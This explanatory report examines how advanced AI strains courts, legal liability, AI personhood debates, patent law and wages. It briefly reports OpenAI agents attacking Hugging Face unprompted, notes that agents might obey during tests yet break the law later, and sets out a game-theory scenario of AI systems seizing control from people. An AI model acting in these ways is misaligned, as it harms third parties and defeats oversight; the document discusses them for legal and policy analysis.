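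Even before chatbots existed, software made it easy to flood government agencies with fake public comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million. Officials could catch many of the fakes because they repeated the same wording. AI can word each comment differently, so an agency can no longer treat a large number of varied comments as a sign of public feeling. It can still read them for arguments and facts it hadn't considered, but a random survey would better measure how many people care.

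### What a court can do about volume

A court could restore the filter by charging more to file. *Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice* (Howell, 2026) proposes charging for AI-generated filings and refunding the money if the tribunal accepts the case. With a $200 charge, someone with a 90% chance of acceptance would expect to lose $20, and someone with a 20% chance would expect to lose $160. That should discourage weak claims more than strong ones. But the charge works only if people know their chances, and a Commission official told Australian senators that AI tools can make unrealistically optimistic predictions. A person with a 20% chance who believes it is 90% will pay the $200 and file. Charging only for AI use would also give people a reason to hide it, so a charge on every filing would be easier to enforce.

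Fees alone may not slow the growth much. The federal filing fee is $405, about twice the typical state fee, yet the number of self-represented plaintiffs still doubled. For many of them, the difficulty of suing seems to have been a bigger obstacle than money. The Commission has even less protection. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026) explains that the losing side there rarely has to pay the winner's costs, so an applicant with a weak case risks little.

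Page limits cut reading time without keeping anyone out, but they won't reduce the number of claims, because a chatbot can write short documents easily too. A limit on motions might save more time. Since 20 October the Fair Work Commission has instead required people to say how they used AI and to check the facts and cases it gave them. Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance* says the Commission can ignore documents that break these rules, order the person to pay costs or dismiss the case. It is too soon to know whether the rules have deterred anyone.

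Courts can also use AI for sorting and routine checks, whether or not it should ever decide a case. The Commission is building a tool to check workplace agreements for missing or doubtful terms before a member reviews them, and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. Software that sorts claims needs careful testing, because the complaints with the most citations in Cohen-Sasson's sample were not the strongest. Staff can do some of this work too. In a Commission trial, they try to contact both sides within 14 days and settle the dispute informally, and the Commission says early results are good.

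More judges would help. In the queue example with 90 filings, a second judge would cut the average wait from 37 days to less than five. But Congress last expanded the federal bench substantially in 1990, and each new judge needs Senate confirmation.

Finally, legislators can narrow the right to bring a claim. An Australian bill from June 2026 would let the Commission require people whose case it had dismissed as hopeless to get permission before filing similar ones. That would help with repeat filers, but 79% of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's American sample came from plaintiffs appearing for the first time. Another part of the bill would do more to save time, because the Commission would no longer have to decide whether a worker was dismissed from their job before trying to settle the dispute.

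The lead times below are estimates, except where they give a date or a recorded interval.

| Choice | Lead time | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or refundable fees | Months where a court sets its own fees; a year or more if legislators must agree | People with small, valid claims who have little cash but don't qualify for a waiver |
| Limits on pages or motions | Six months to a year; the Commission's AI rules took seven months from draft to effect | People with complicated claims, or who can't tell which facts matter |
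| AI triage | One to three years, including tests on closed cases | People with unusual claims that the software misreads |
| More judges | Several years; the last large US federal expansion was in 1990 | Taxpayers, or other services that need the same money |
| Narrower rights | A year or more; the Australian bill came less than four months after Hatcher asked for new powers, but a bill still has to pass | Anyone with a valid claim of the kind the law removes |

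A court that waits until cases pile up will probably choose fees or page limits, because it can introduce them quickly. These measures put much of the burden on the people with the least money or skill. More judges and well-tested software spread the burden more fairly but take longer to put in place, so a court that wants them has to start before its delays become serious.

### What human-level AI would add

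The evidence so far is about AI that drafts documents for people who run their own cases. These drafts sometimes include invented facts or irrelevant arguments, and AI has not measurably raised the share of self-represented plaintiffs who win. Even so, the number of self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts has roughly doubled since chatbots became common, and AI is probably the main reason.

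Human-level AI could run a whole case, from noticing that a claim exists to collecting evidence and answering the other side's motions. Suppose landlords wrongly kept the deposits of 1,000 tenants, of whom 50 now sue. If every tenant had an AI agent that could check the lease and file a claim, and half let it do so, the court would receive 500 claims. Most would have merit, so a judge couldn't dismiss them at the start. Self-representation might also increase in patent and securities cases, where it has hardly grown so far.

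The same ability could also keep cases out of court. A capable and honest adviser would tell people when they were likely to lose. Landlords who expected every tenant to sue might return deposits, and agents like those Krier imagines could settle many of the remaining disputes before anyone filed. But courts are likely to get the extra claims before they see these reductions. The extra claims need only cheaper drafting, while the reductions depend on better judgement, and today's chatbots often give bad advice about a case's prospects.

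## What the law must settle about AI judgement, responsibility and agents

Courts have to apply rules that assume a human mind. A person must decide the case, and most findings of blame depend on somebody's intent or carelessness. Only people and the organisations they form can own things or sue, and an invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a skilled worker. Human-level AI would strain all of these rules. Judges can adapt some one case at a time, but others will be hard to change once businesses depend on them.

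### Who may judge

Many American judges already use AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used one for legal research. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer didn't decide the case. Some judges hope that asking models such questions will make their reading of legal texts more objective. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. A judge who consults a model still chooses the model and words the question.

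In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a language model would decide a whole case. They reused an experiment in which 31 federal judges had ruled on a simulated war crimes appeal. The four versions of the appeal varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had another language model write and then edited themselves.

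In their follow-up, they asked GPT-5 a more ordinary question, which state's law applies to a car accident. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had chosen it only 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, so not every model follows rules strictly.

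Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a person can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. That is plausible for the war crimes case but less convincing for the car accident, where the judges didn't favour the more sympathetic side either, so sympathy doesn't explain their answers. Some legal tests leave room for discretion, but Posner has said some judges also made plain errors of fact or law. Both experiments also gave the model a tidy written record, whereas a trial judge often has to decide which witness is lying.

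### Why someone might want a human decision

One reason is that existing law doesn't determine the answer in every case. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Alston and Lehr describe three kinds of case that computation can't settle. In the first, the facts are of a type that legislators never foresaw. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts, but it is unclear whether they meet a standard such as "reasonable". In the third, the conflicting values have no common unit, such as one family's privacy and another's safety. A capable model could write a good opinion in any of these cases, but Alston and Lehr argue that the answer depends on values people still dispute, so it matters who chooses.

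Chakravarti (2026) argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that jurors in criminal trials have to feel the gravity of possibly punishing an innocent person. An AI tool can report how much uncertainty there is, but jurors must also consider what kind of doubt they have, since it may mean that they should talk for longer or that the prosecution hasn't proved its case.

Posner adds that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he says much the same about human judges, whose published opinions often leave out how they really decided, so this is a weak reason to prefer them. A better reason is that the legal system has ways to deal with a bad judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people. In October a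 federal appeals court cancelled a later ruling in the case and sent the dispute to a different judge. If every court used the same model, reassigning a case might not put it before a different judge, and the same mistake could recur in thousands of cases before anyone noticed.

Legislators can protect human decisions with a right or with a ban. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to refuse decisions made by software alone if the effects are legal or similarly serious, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law allows. California has banned arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a contract can use instead of a court, from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI from January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). A Quebec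 court has already annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. California is applying a similar idea to employment. From July 2027, an employer there who relies mainly on software to dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

For small disputes, a right to a human judge works better than a ban on AI judges. Two traders arguing over $3,000 might both prefer a machine's ruling tomorrow to a person's in a year, and the American Arbitration Association has built an AI platform intended to resolve disputes faster and much more cheaply. But companies may put consent to AI judging into terms that customers never read. A legislature could prevent this by letting people agree to an AI decision only after the dispute has begun.

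Courts can work out their own use of AI without much help. Appeals courts are already correcting judges who misuse it, and a New York bill would bar judges from relying on invented legal authorities (Post-Journal, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions*, 2026). Some researchers are trying to identify the parts of a court's work where AI would not deny anyone a fair hearing (Legal Theory Blog, *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, 2026). The law needs to settle consent to AI arbitration sooner, because once millions of contracts depend on that consent, the companies that wrote them will fight any change.

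### Who may give legal advice

US states forbid people to practise law without a licence, which protects clients from incompetent advice and lawyers from competition. The definitions vary, but generally anyone may publish a guide to tenancy law, while only a lawyer may advise a particular tenant on her lease. Chatbots now routinely give people this kind of individual advice.

A state could enforce the rule against AI companies, drop it for software that warns users of its limits, or license AI services based on how their clients fare. Enforcement would be unpopular and probably ineffective, because so many people already use chatbots to prepare their claims. Utah's supreme court began a supervised trial of unconventional legal services in 2020, which is one way to find out whether clients come to harm. California's new statute instead bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative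 AI, but it doesn't define "delegate".

Some judges are setting their own rules on AI. In November a lawyer in an Illinois federal court answered nearly every question by typing on his phone and reading from the screen, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*. The judge found no invented citations in his written submissions, but she banned both lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI in her courtroom during arguments and trials. The ban inconveniences the lawyer, but it may deprive people who represent themselves of their only adviser.

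If lawmakers delay, chatbots will probably become accepted as a source of legal advice, because people are using them whatever the statutes say. But their users won't have the protections that come with a licence. A client can sue a careless lawyer or complain to the bar, and many lawyers carry insurance. Somebody still has to decide who pays when a tenant loses her home because of a chatbot's advice.

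### Who answers for what an AI agent does

When a firm's buyer orders steel, agency law makes the firm a party to the contract because it authorised her to buy or let the seller think it had. If she injures someone by doing her job carelessly, the firm usually has to pay. AI agents don't fit these rules. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, from 2006, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent.

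That works well enough for simple mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when an AI agent causes harm that no person intended. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. If employees had done the same, prosecutors could have charged them, and Hugging Face could have argued that their employer must pay. But serious crimes usually require intent, and an employer is normally liable for an employee's act only if that act was a legal wrong. Software has no legal duties, so it can't commit a legal wrong. A victim must instead prove that some person was careless in building, testing or supervising the agent, which is hard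 when even the developers didn't expect what it did.

Strict liability would remove that burden. It makes whoever runs an activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were, as American courts already do for blasting with explosives. Compare it with negligence, under which a common test finds a firm careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that loss. Take an agent that does $100,000 of harm in one job out of 1,000, or $100 per job on average. A test costing $60 per job would halve the risk and so save $50. A firm that skips the test isn't negligent, and the victims bear the whole loss. Under strict liability the firm pays them. It still wouldn't buy the test, but it would have a reason to look for a cheaper one. It would also stop doing jobs that are worth only $80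 to it, which under negligence it would carry on doing at other people's expense.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has argued for the opposite rule once machines are safer than people. If a self-driving truck causes fewer crashes than a human driver, making its manufacturer pay for every crash while the driver pays only for careless ones would discourage people from switching to the truck. This argument works for tasks where we can count the accidents caused by both machines and people, but it doesn't help much with a swarm of agents doing something no employee has ever done.

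Legislators have filled some of the gap. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who built or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove fault. But it only covers individuals, for injury and for damage to private property or data, so a company hacked by an agent couldn't claim compensation under it.

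### Agents that obey the law

Lawsuits come after the damage, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt whoever caused it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. It defines these agents as able to do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, a definition that the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* repeats. Ordinary software doesn't need this rule because a person decides each step, but an agent told to raise a company's profits might find that it can do so through fraud.

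The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. The legal half would give AI agents duties without making them legal persons, so a court could find that an agent had broken the law even though it owned nothing and had no rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that aren't legal persons. For example, an inheritance that the heirs haven't yet accepted can owe tax.

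The developer's technical task is to make the agent refuse illegal orders and then show that it does. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think this matters most before a government gives agents official power, since human officials can refuse an unlawful order. This is also the part most likely to fail, because an agent might behave during tests and break the law later, when it has more to gain or less reason to expect a check. Even an obedient agent would have to decide what the law is, and lawyers disagree about questions such as whether a tax scheme is legal. An accountant couldn't use an agent that refused every doubtful transaction, but the agent would protect nobody if it accepted every arguable excuse.

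The question of who pays for a botched order or a misleading chatbot can wait for judges to settle over several years, because each case is small and money can repair most of the harm. But judges can't make a system follow the law once an agency has bought it and started using it, so a government that wants law-following agents has to ask for them in the contract. It will also need people who can test whether the supplier delivered them.

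### Whether AI systems may own, contract or sue

It makes little sense to impose a legal duty on an AI system that has nothing to lose. If the system owns no property, for example, a fine in practice falls on its owner. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let highly capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, because this would make people safer. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights. In a summary for Lawfare, they compare the proposal to the rights that corporations and countries already have.

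Their argument comes from game theory. The numbers here are invented, and each cell gives the result for people and then for AI systems.

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can keep the peace or attack, which here means destroying the other side or disabling it for good, such as by deleting a model or seizing control from people. Attacking gives either side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

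Now suppose that peaceful trade is worth an extra T to each side. Peace then gives 3 + T, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack when T is above 1. A long series of small deals could raise T above 1 without either side having to trust the other with much at once. But the gains exist only if an AI system can keep what it earns and hold people to their promises, and it currently can't do either.

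Trade doesn't remove the danger. If one side expects an attack, its best reply is still to attack, since 1 is better than 0. Each side therefore needs some reason to expect peace. And if AI systems became so capable that people had little to offer them, T would fall below 1 for the machines and the dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein write that these rights are "not a panacea" and list many ways a catastrophe could still happen. They see the rights as a foundation for imposing duties directly on AI, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties without granting the rights.

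A serious objection to letting AI systems own property is that property also brings power. An AI system that works all night and copies itself at little cost could quickly become rich and spend the money on lobbying or more computers. Narayanan would forbid AI to own companies for roughly this reason. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, granting it rights would mainly give its developers another way to shelter their assets.

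### State bans on AI personhood

By contrast, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four American states that bar AI from legal personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's bill had passed the legislature by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and the governor signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. In Oklahoma the House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and a Senate committee approved it in April.

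The older laws deny personhood to many things besides AI. Idaho's, from 2022, also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's adds weather and plants, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Newer bills go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI "nonsentient", and AI Frontiers finds that this bill and similar ones in Missouri and Wisconsin would stop AI from marrying, owning property, running a company or bearing responsibility for harm. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill told reporters AI should have no more rights than "a hammer would" and mentioned people who try to marry chatbots.

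The bans on AI personhood change little today, since no American court treats AI as a person. A rule that AI can't bear responsibility is useful because it keeps a company from blaming its software, but it might also prevent the duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A ban may be easier to avoid than its sponsors expect, because software that isn't a legal person might still control a company that is. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that some American company laws would let software control a limited liability company with no human members.

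A legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently. They would still be better with an expiry date. A grant of property rights would be much harder to reverse, because AI systems' lenders, customers and employees would by then depend on their contracts. The uncertainty is therefore a good reason to wait. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, the rights have to exist before either side feels threatened, and nobody knows how a legislature would recognise that moment. Meanwhile, a state could study narrower arrangements, such as requiring an agent's owner to set aside an insured fund to pay victims.

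### When the skilled person has an AI

Some legal standards depend on what people can ordinarily do. A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of a competent doctor, so if most competent doctors come to check their diagnoses with AI, one who doesn't may be negligent. Patent law has the most far-reaching standard of this kind. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in her field on the date she applied. This imaginary person knows the relevant publications and has ordinary creativity.

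In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), Abbott argues that once ordinary researchers use machines that can invent, the skilled person by whose standard patent law judges obviousness should become a person using such a machine, and later perhaps just the machine. A human chemist knows one field and can try a few dozen compounds. An AI system can draw on everything ever published and rank a million compounds overnight, so a molecule that would astonish the chemist may be among its first ten suggestions. As the machines improve, more inventions will count as obvious, until nearly all do and patents as we know them end.

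If courts reject Abbott's approach and go on imagining a chemist without AI, companies could patent whatever their machines produce, perhaps thousands of compounds at a time, and charge anyone who later needs one. An American appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, in a case where Abbott represented a man who had named his AI system as the inventor on a patent application. That rule would limit such patents only a little, because a company can still name researchers who contributed something to the invention.

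Abbott suggests that courts could ask whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention. They would need a model whose training data didn't include it, which is harder to find after the invention is published, and they would have to decide how many attempts to allow. If the model produces a given molecule in 5% of runs, it has a 40% chance of producing it at least once in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. The limit on attempts could therefore determine whether the molecule is considered obvious, and so unpatentable.

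He also suggests looking at economic evidence, such as whether an invention met a need that others had long failed to meet. For medicines, economics may matter more than inventiveness. Finding a molecule could become nearly free while testing it on thousands of patients remains expensive, and a company won't pay for the trials if rivals can copy the result at once. The United States already gives some new drugs protection that doesn't depend on a patent, lasting five years for most new chemical drugs and 12 for biological ones. Congress could rely less on patents and lengthen this protection for products that need expensive trials.

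Judges can raise the standard for non-obviousness gradually, since they already consider what tools are ordinary in a field. A patent application from 2027 will be judged by what was obvious in 2027, even if the lawsuit comes in 2035, so old patents wouldn't all become invalid when a better model appears. But a company choosing drugs to develop next year has to guess whether a court will uphold its patents, and it may drop a promising molecule because an AI system found it too easily. Congress can fix that without knowing when human-level AI will arrive, because machines that suggest molecules are already in use.

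## Whether human work keeps its price, and what employers and professions must decide

If a machine can do most of what a chemist, lawyer or accountant does, the employer has to decide what that person's work is still worth. Two economic papers that model human-level AI are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Wages collapse in one paper, and workers as a group end up better off in the other, but in both models pay depends on whether there are still tasks machines can't do, how many machines there are, and what they cost to run.

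### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which is roughly the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy. In their model, people can do all the tasks, and machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, a limit that rises over time. The economy needs every kind of task, and more of one makes up poorly for less of another, much as extra bricklayers can't replace a missing electrician.

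When machines take over some tasks, the economy produces more, and work that only people can do becomes scarce relative to everything else, so pay rises. But workers who lose their tasks to machines move into the tasks that remain. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, and some go back to competing with machines. From then on, a worker earns only the value of what a machine would produce in her place.

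The table applies the basic version of the model to invented quantities. A machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do, and the wage is 1 when machines cannot do any of the tasks. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with three machines per worker | Wage with nine machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
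| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With K machines and L workers, the wage stays above 1 until machines can do a share K / (K + L) of all tasks, which is 75% with three machines per worker and 90% with nine. Investment in machines therefore protects wages for a while, because workers on the remaining tasks have more machines to work with. At full automation, further investment no longer protects them. With three machines per worker, the economy then produces four times as much as the workers could alone, and the workers receive a quarter of it.

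Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for this race between automation and investment. In the traditional one, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period but never take over all of them. Output and wages both keep growing, at about 2% a year according to the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and five in the other, a range estimated by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Output grows far faster than in the traditional scenario, but wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

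The remaining scenario may matter most to a government, because it doesn't require full human-level AI. In this scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, such as most office tasks, while people keep doing many harder tasks. Wages collapse and recover once investment has caught up, but the recovery would be little comfort to a worker who had spent eight years on half pay.

All four scenarios assume a given speed of automation. The basic model also has only one kind of worker, who always finds a job at some wage. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of star workers can earn more and more while most people's work loses its value.

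### A ceiling set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks where wages end up once AI can do all valuable work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. By AGI he means knowing how to turn computing into any kind of useful work at some finite cost. That cost could still be too high for anyone to want to pay it. His main result is a ceiling on pay:

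highest hourly wage = processors needed to do an hour of the work × hourly price of a processor.

If AI can do an hour of a person's work on one processor that rents for $2 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than $2 for that work. If it needs a hundred processors, the most a person can charge is $200, and a lawyer who charges $150 keeps her clients even though a machine could do her job. If better software then cuts the hundred processors to fifty, the limit falls to $100, and she has to lower her price or lose the work.

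The price of a processor depends on what else it could be used for. If drug companies would pay $20 an hour for each of the same chips, the ceiling on pay for the job that takes a hundred processors rises to $2,000 an hour. People's pay would then depend on how much others would pay for the computing that could replace them.

This protection could be considerable at first. By the figures Restrepo cites, all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But a machine rarely has to copy a brain to do a job. A computer needs only one operation for a multiplication that takes a clerk a minute. Computing capacity also grows quickly, by a factor of about a thousand between 1980 and 2007.

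Restrepo thinks a familiar reply to fears about AI fails for what he calls bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, such as producing energy. The reply is that comparative advantage will leave people the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. But if only people ran power stations, the supply of electricity would stay limited while everything else expanded, so firms would put computing into power stations too. People could go on working beside the machines, at a wage no higher than the ceiling.

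Other work may stay entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging. Pay in these jobs is below the ceiling, because employers would otherwise use machines. Judging is a doubtful example, because a court's backlog grows quickly when it is short of judges, but he presents the list only as an illustration.

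Human work therefore contributes a roughly fixed amount while computing keeps growing, so the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, falls towards zero. If people and computers each produce half of all output this year and computing then doubles annually, people's share is a third next year, a ninth in three years and about 0.1% in ten.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to, they could earn at least their old wages there. So if they choose to stay outside, they must be earning at least as much. The argument weakens if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, although Restrepo expects AI to make those more plentiful as well.

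This proof is compatible with Korinek and Suh because the two papers measure from different starting points. Restrepo's guarantee compares AGI with an economy that has no useful computing. Wages in the table also never fall below their starting level of 1.00. But in a country with three machines per worker and half its tasks automated, pay would fall by more than half, from 2.25 to 1.00, without violating the guarantee. Workers today already earn more because they have computers, so they could lose much of that gain. The guarantee also covers only total wages, which can rise while translators' wages fall.

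How workers get to that point depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and workers move gradually to others. If computing is plentiful and each advance depends on better software, a single release can suddenly eliminate the extra pay a skill commands, while people whose skills AI still lacks earn more than ever. Restrepo considers how to help workers share these risks a central policy question.

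### Jobs people want people to do

Some work might keep its price because customers refuse to accept it from a machine. Korinek and Suh use the word "nostalgic" for jobs, such as priest or judge, that society reserves for humans although machines could do them. With enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even when full automation is technically possible.

Restrepo doubts that many preferences of this kind would survive. He imagines an AI therapist that performs as well as the best humans, is available at any hour and never tires. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child better medical treatment because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough extra computing makes up for whatever the machine lacks. If some customers would refuse a machine at any price, the ceiling doesn't apply to the people who serve them.

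One objection, raised in a discussion with the economist Alex Imas on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that human work would receive a shrinking share of the economy's income. People would spend part of their income on one another's services and part on goods from automated firms, but machines would never buy a coffee from a human barista, so money would keep leaving the human part of the economy. Pay could still rise as that share shrank, since the barista could earn more every year in an economy that grew even faster.

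### Pay may move before jobs

On 29 October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the effects of AI will probably appear in wages before they appear in unemployment figures, where most people look for them. All three work on the economics of AGI for Google DeepMind.

Imas summarises the essay as a study of competence, which is how well an AI agent does a particular job such as coding, and coordination, which is how well many agents work together. Agents have become far more competent while the economy has changed little, and the essay attributes this partly to coordination, which most tests of AI don't measure. A firm can have an excellent AI programmer and still need people to agree on a design, divide the work and notice when two parts don't fit. Firms are limited in size partly because coordinating more staff gets too hard. Agents that coordinated well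 could remove that limit, and a few enormous firms might then replace many ordinary ones.

Wages could fall before jobs disappear. Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026), an Italian report on the essay, describes a thought experiment involving a few workers in which pay drops both for specialists and for the people who coordinate them. A translation agency, for example, might keep its ten translators but refuse them a raise because software could replace each of them at a known price. Nobody loses a job, so the employment figures look healthy. The essay therefore treats stable employment as weak evidence that AI is having no effect.

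So far the best American payroll data show the opposite order.

### What payroll and survey data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Their follow-up, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), extended the comparison to June 2026 and found no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

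The 19% gap compares two changes in young people's employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their employment has fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three-fifths, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap.

Employers opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. Base pay has changed little, which is evidence against the prediction that wages change first but doesn't refute it, because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers often find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut somebody's salary.

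The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers do their jobs. Young people have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. This is roughly what one would expect from a technology trained on text.

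Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations predates the widespread use of generative AI. The 2025 version reported a 16% decline after allowing for changes at each worker's firm, but that kind of estimate has since become more sensitive to the method they choose.

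The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also finds falling junior employment. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions studies of the United States and Britain in which hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI weakened from 2022. That is a little early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year.

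The economists Lambert and Schindler have proposed remote work as a rival explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and beginners may learn less when they work apart from the people who could teach them. Employers would then have reason to prefer experienced staff, whatever AI could do. The Stanford gap remains after allowing for remote work, but AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. The cause matters for policy, because if it is remote work, firms could solve much of the problem by bringing trainees and their supervisors back to the same office.

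Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to look for the effect among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who hadn't been to university.

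They found no significant rise in any of these comparisons. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by almost two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They also tested whether unemployment was linked to an occupation's exposure to AI or to whether it could be done from home, and found some evidence of a link with working from home. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had feared the highest graduate unemployment in years, but that didn't happen this summer.

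The two American studies can both be right. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now manages a shop is missing from a software firm's payroll, but she isn't unemployed. She may still have lost a good deal, because she earns less and isn't learning her trade. The 10% growth in less exposed occupations suggests that many young people have found work of some kind.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official data on earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time. Their earnings and hours hardly changed, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. But the data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks, and a study of people who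 already have jobs may miss a freeze on hiring.

### Why good job figures say little about human-level AI

These studies measure the effect of tools that do part of a job, in firms that have mostly just begun to use them. None observed human-level AI, because employers don't have it. The studies therefore give little support to a forecast that every job is safe because Danish pay was stable in 2024, or to a forecast of mass unemployment based on the 19% gap.

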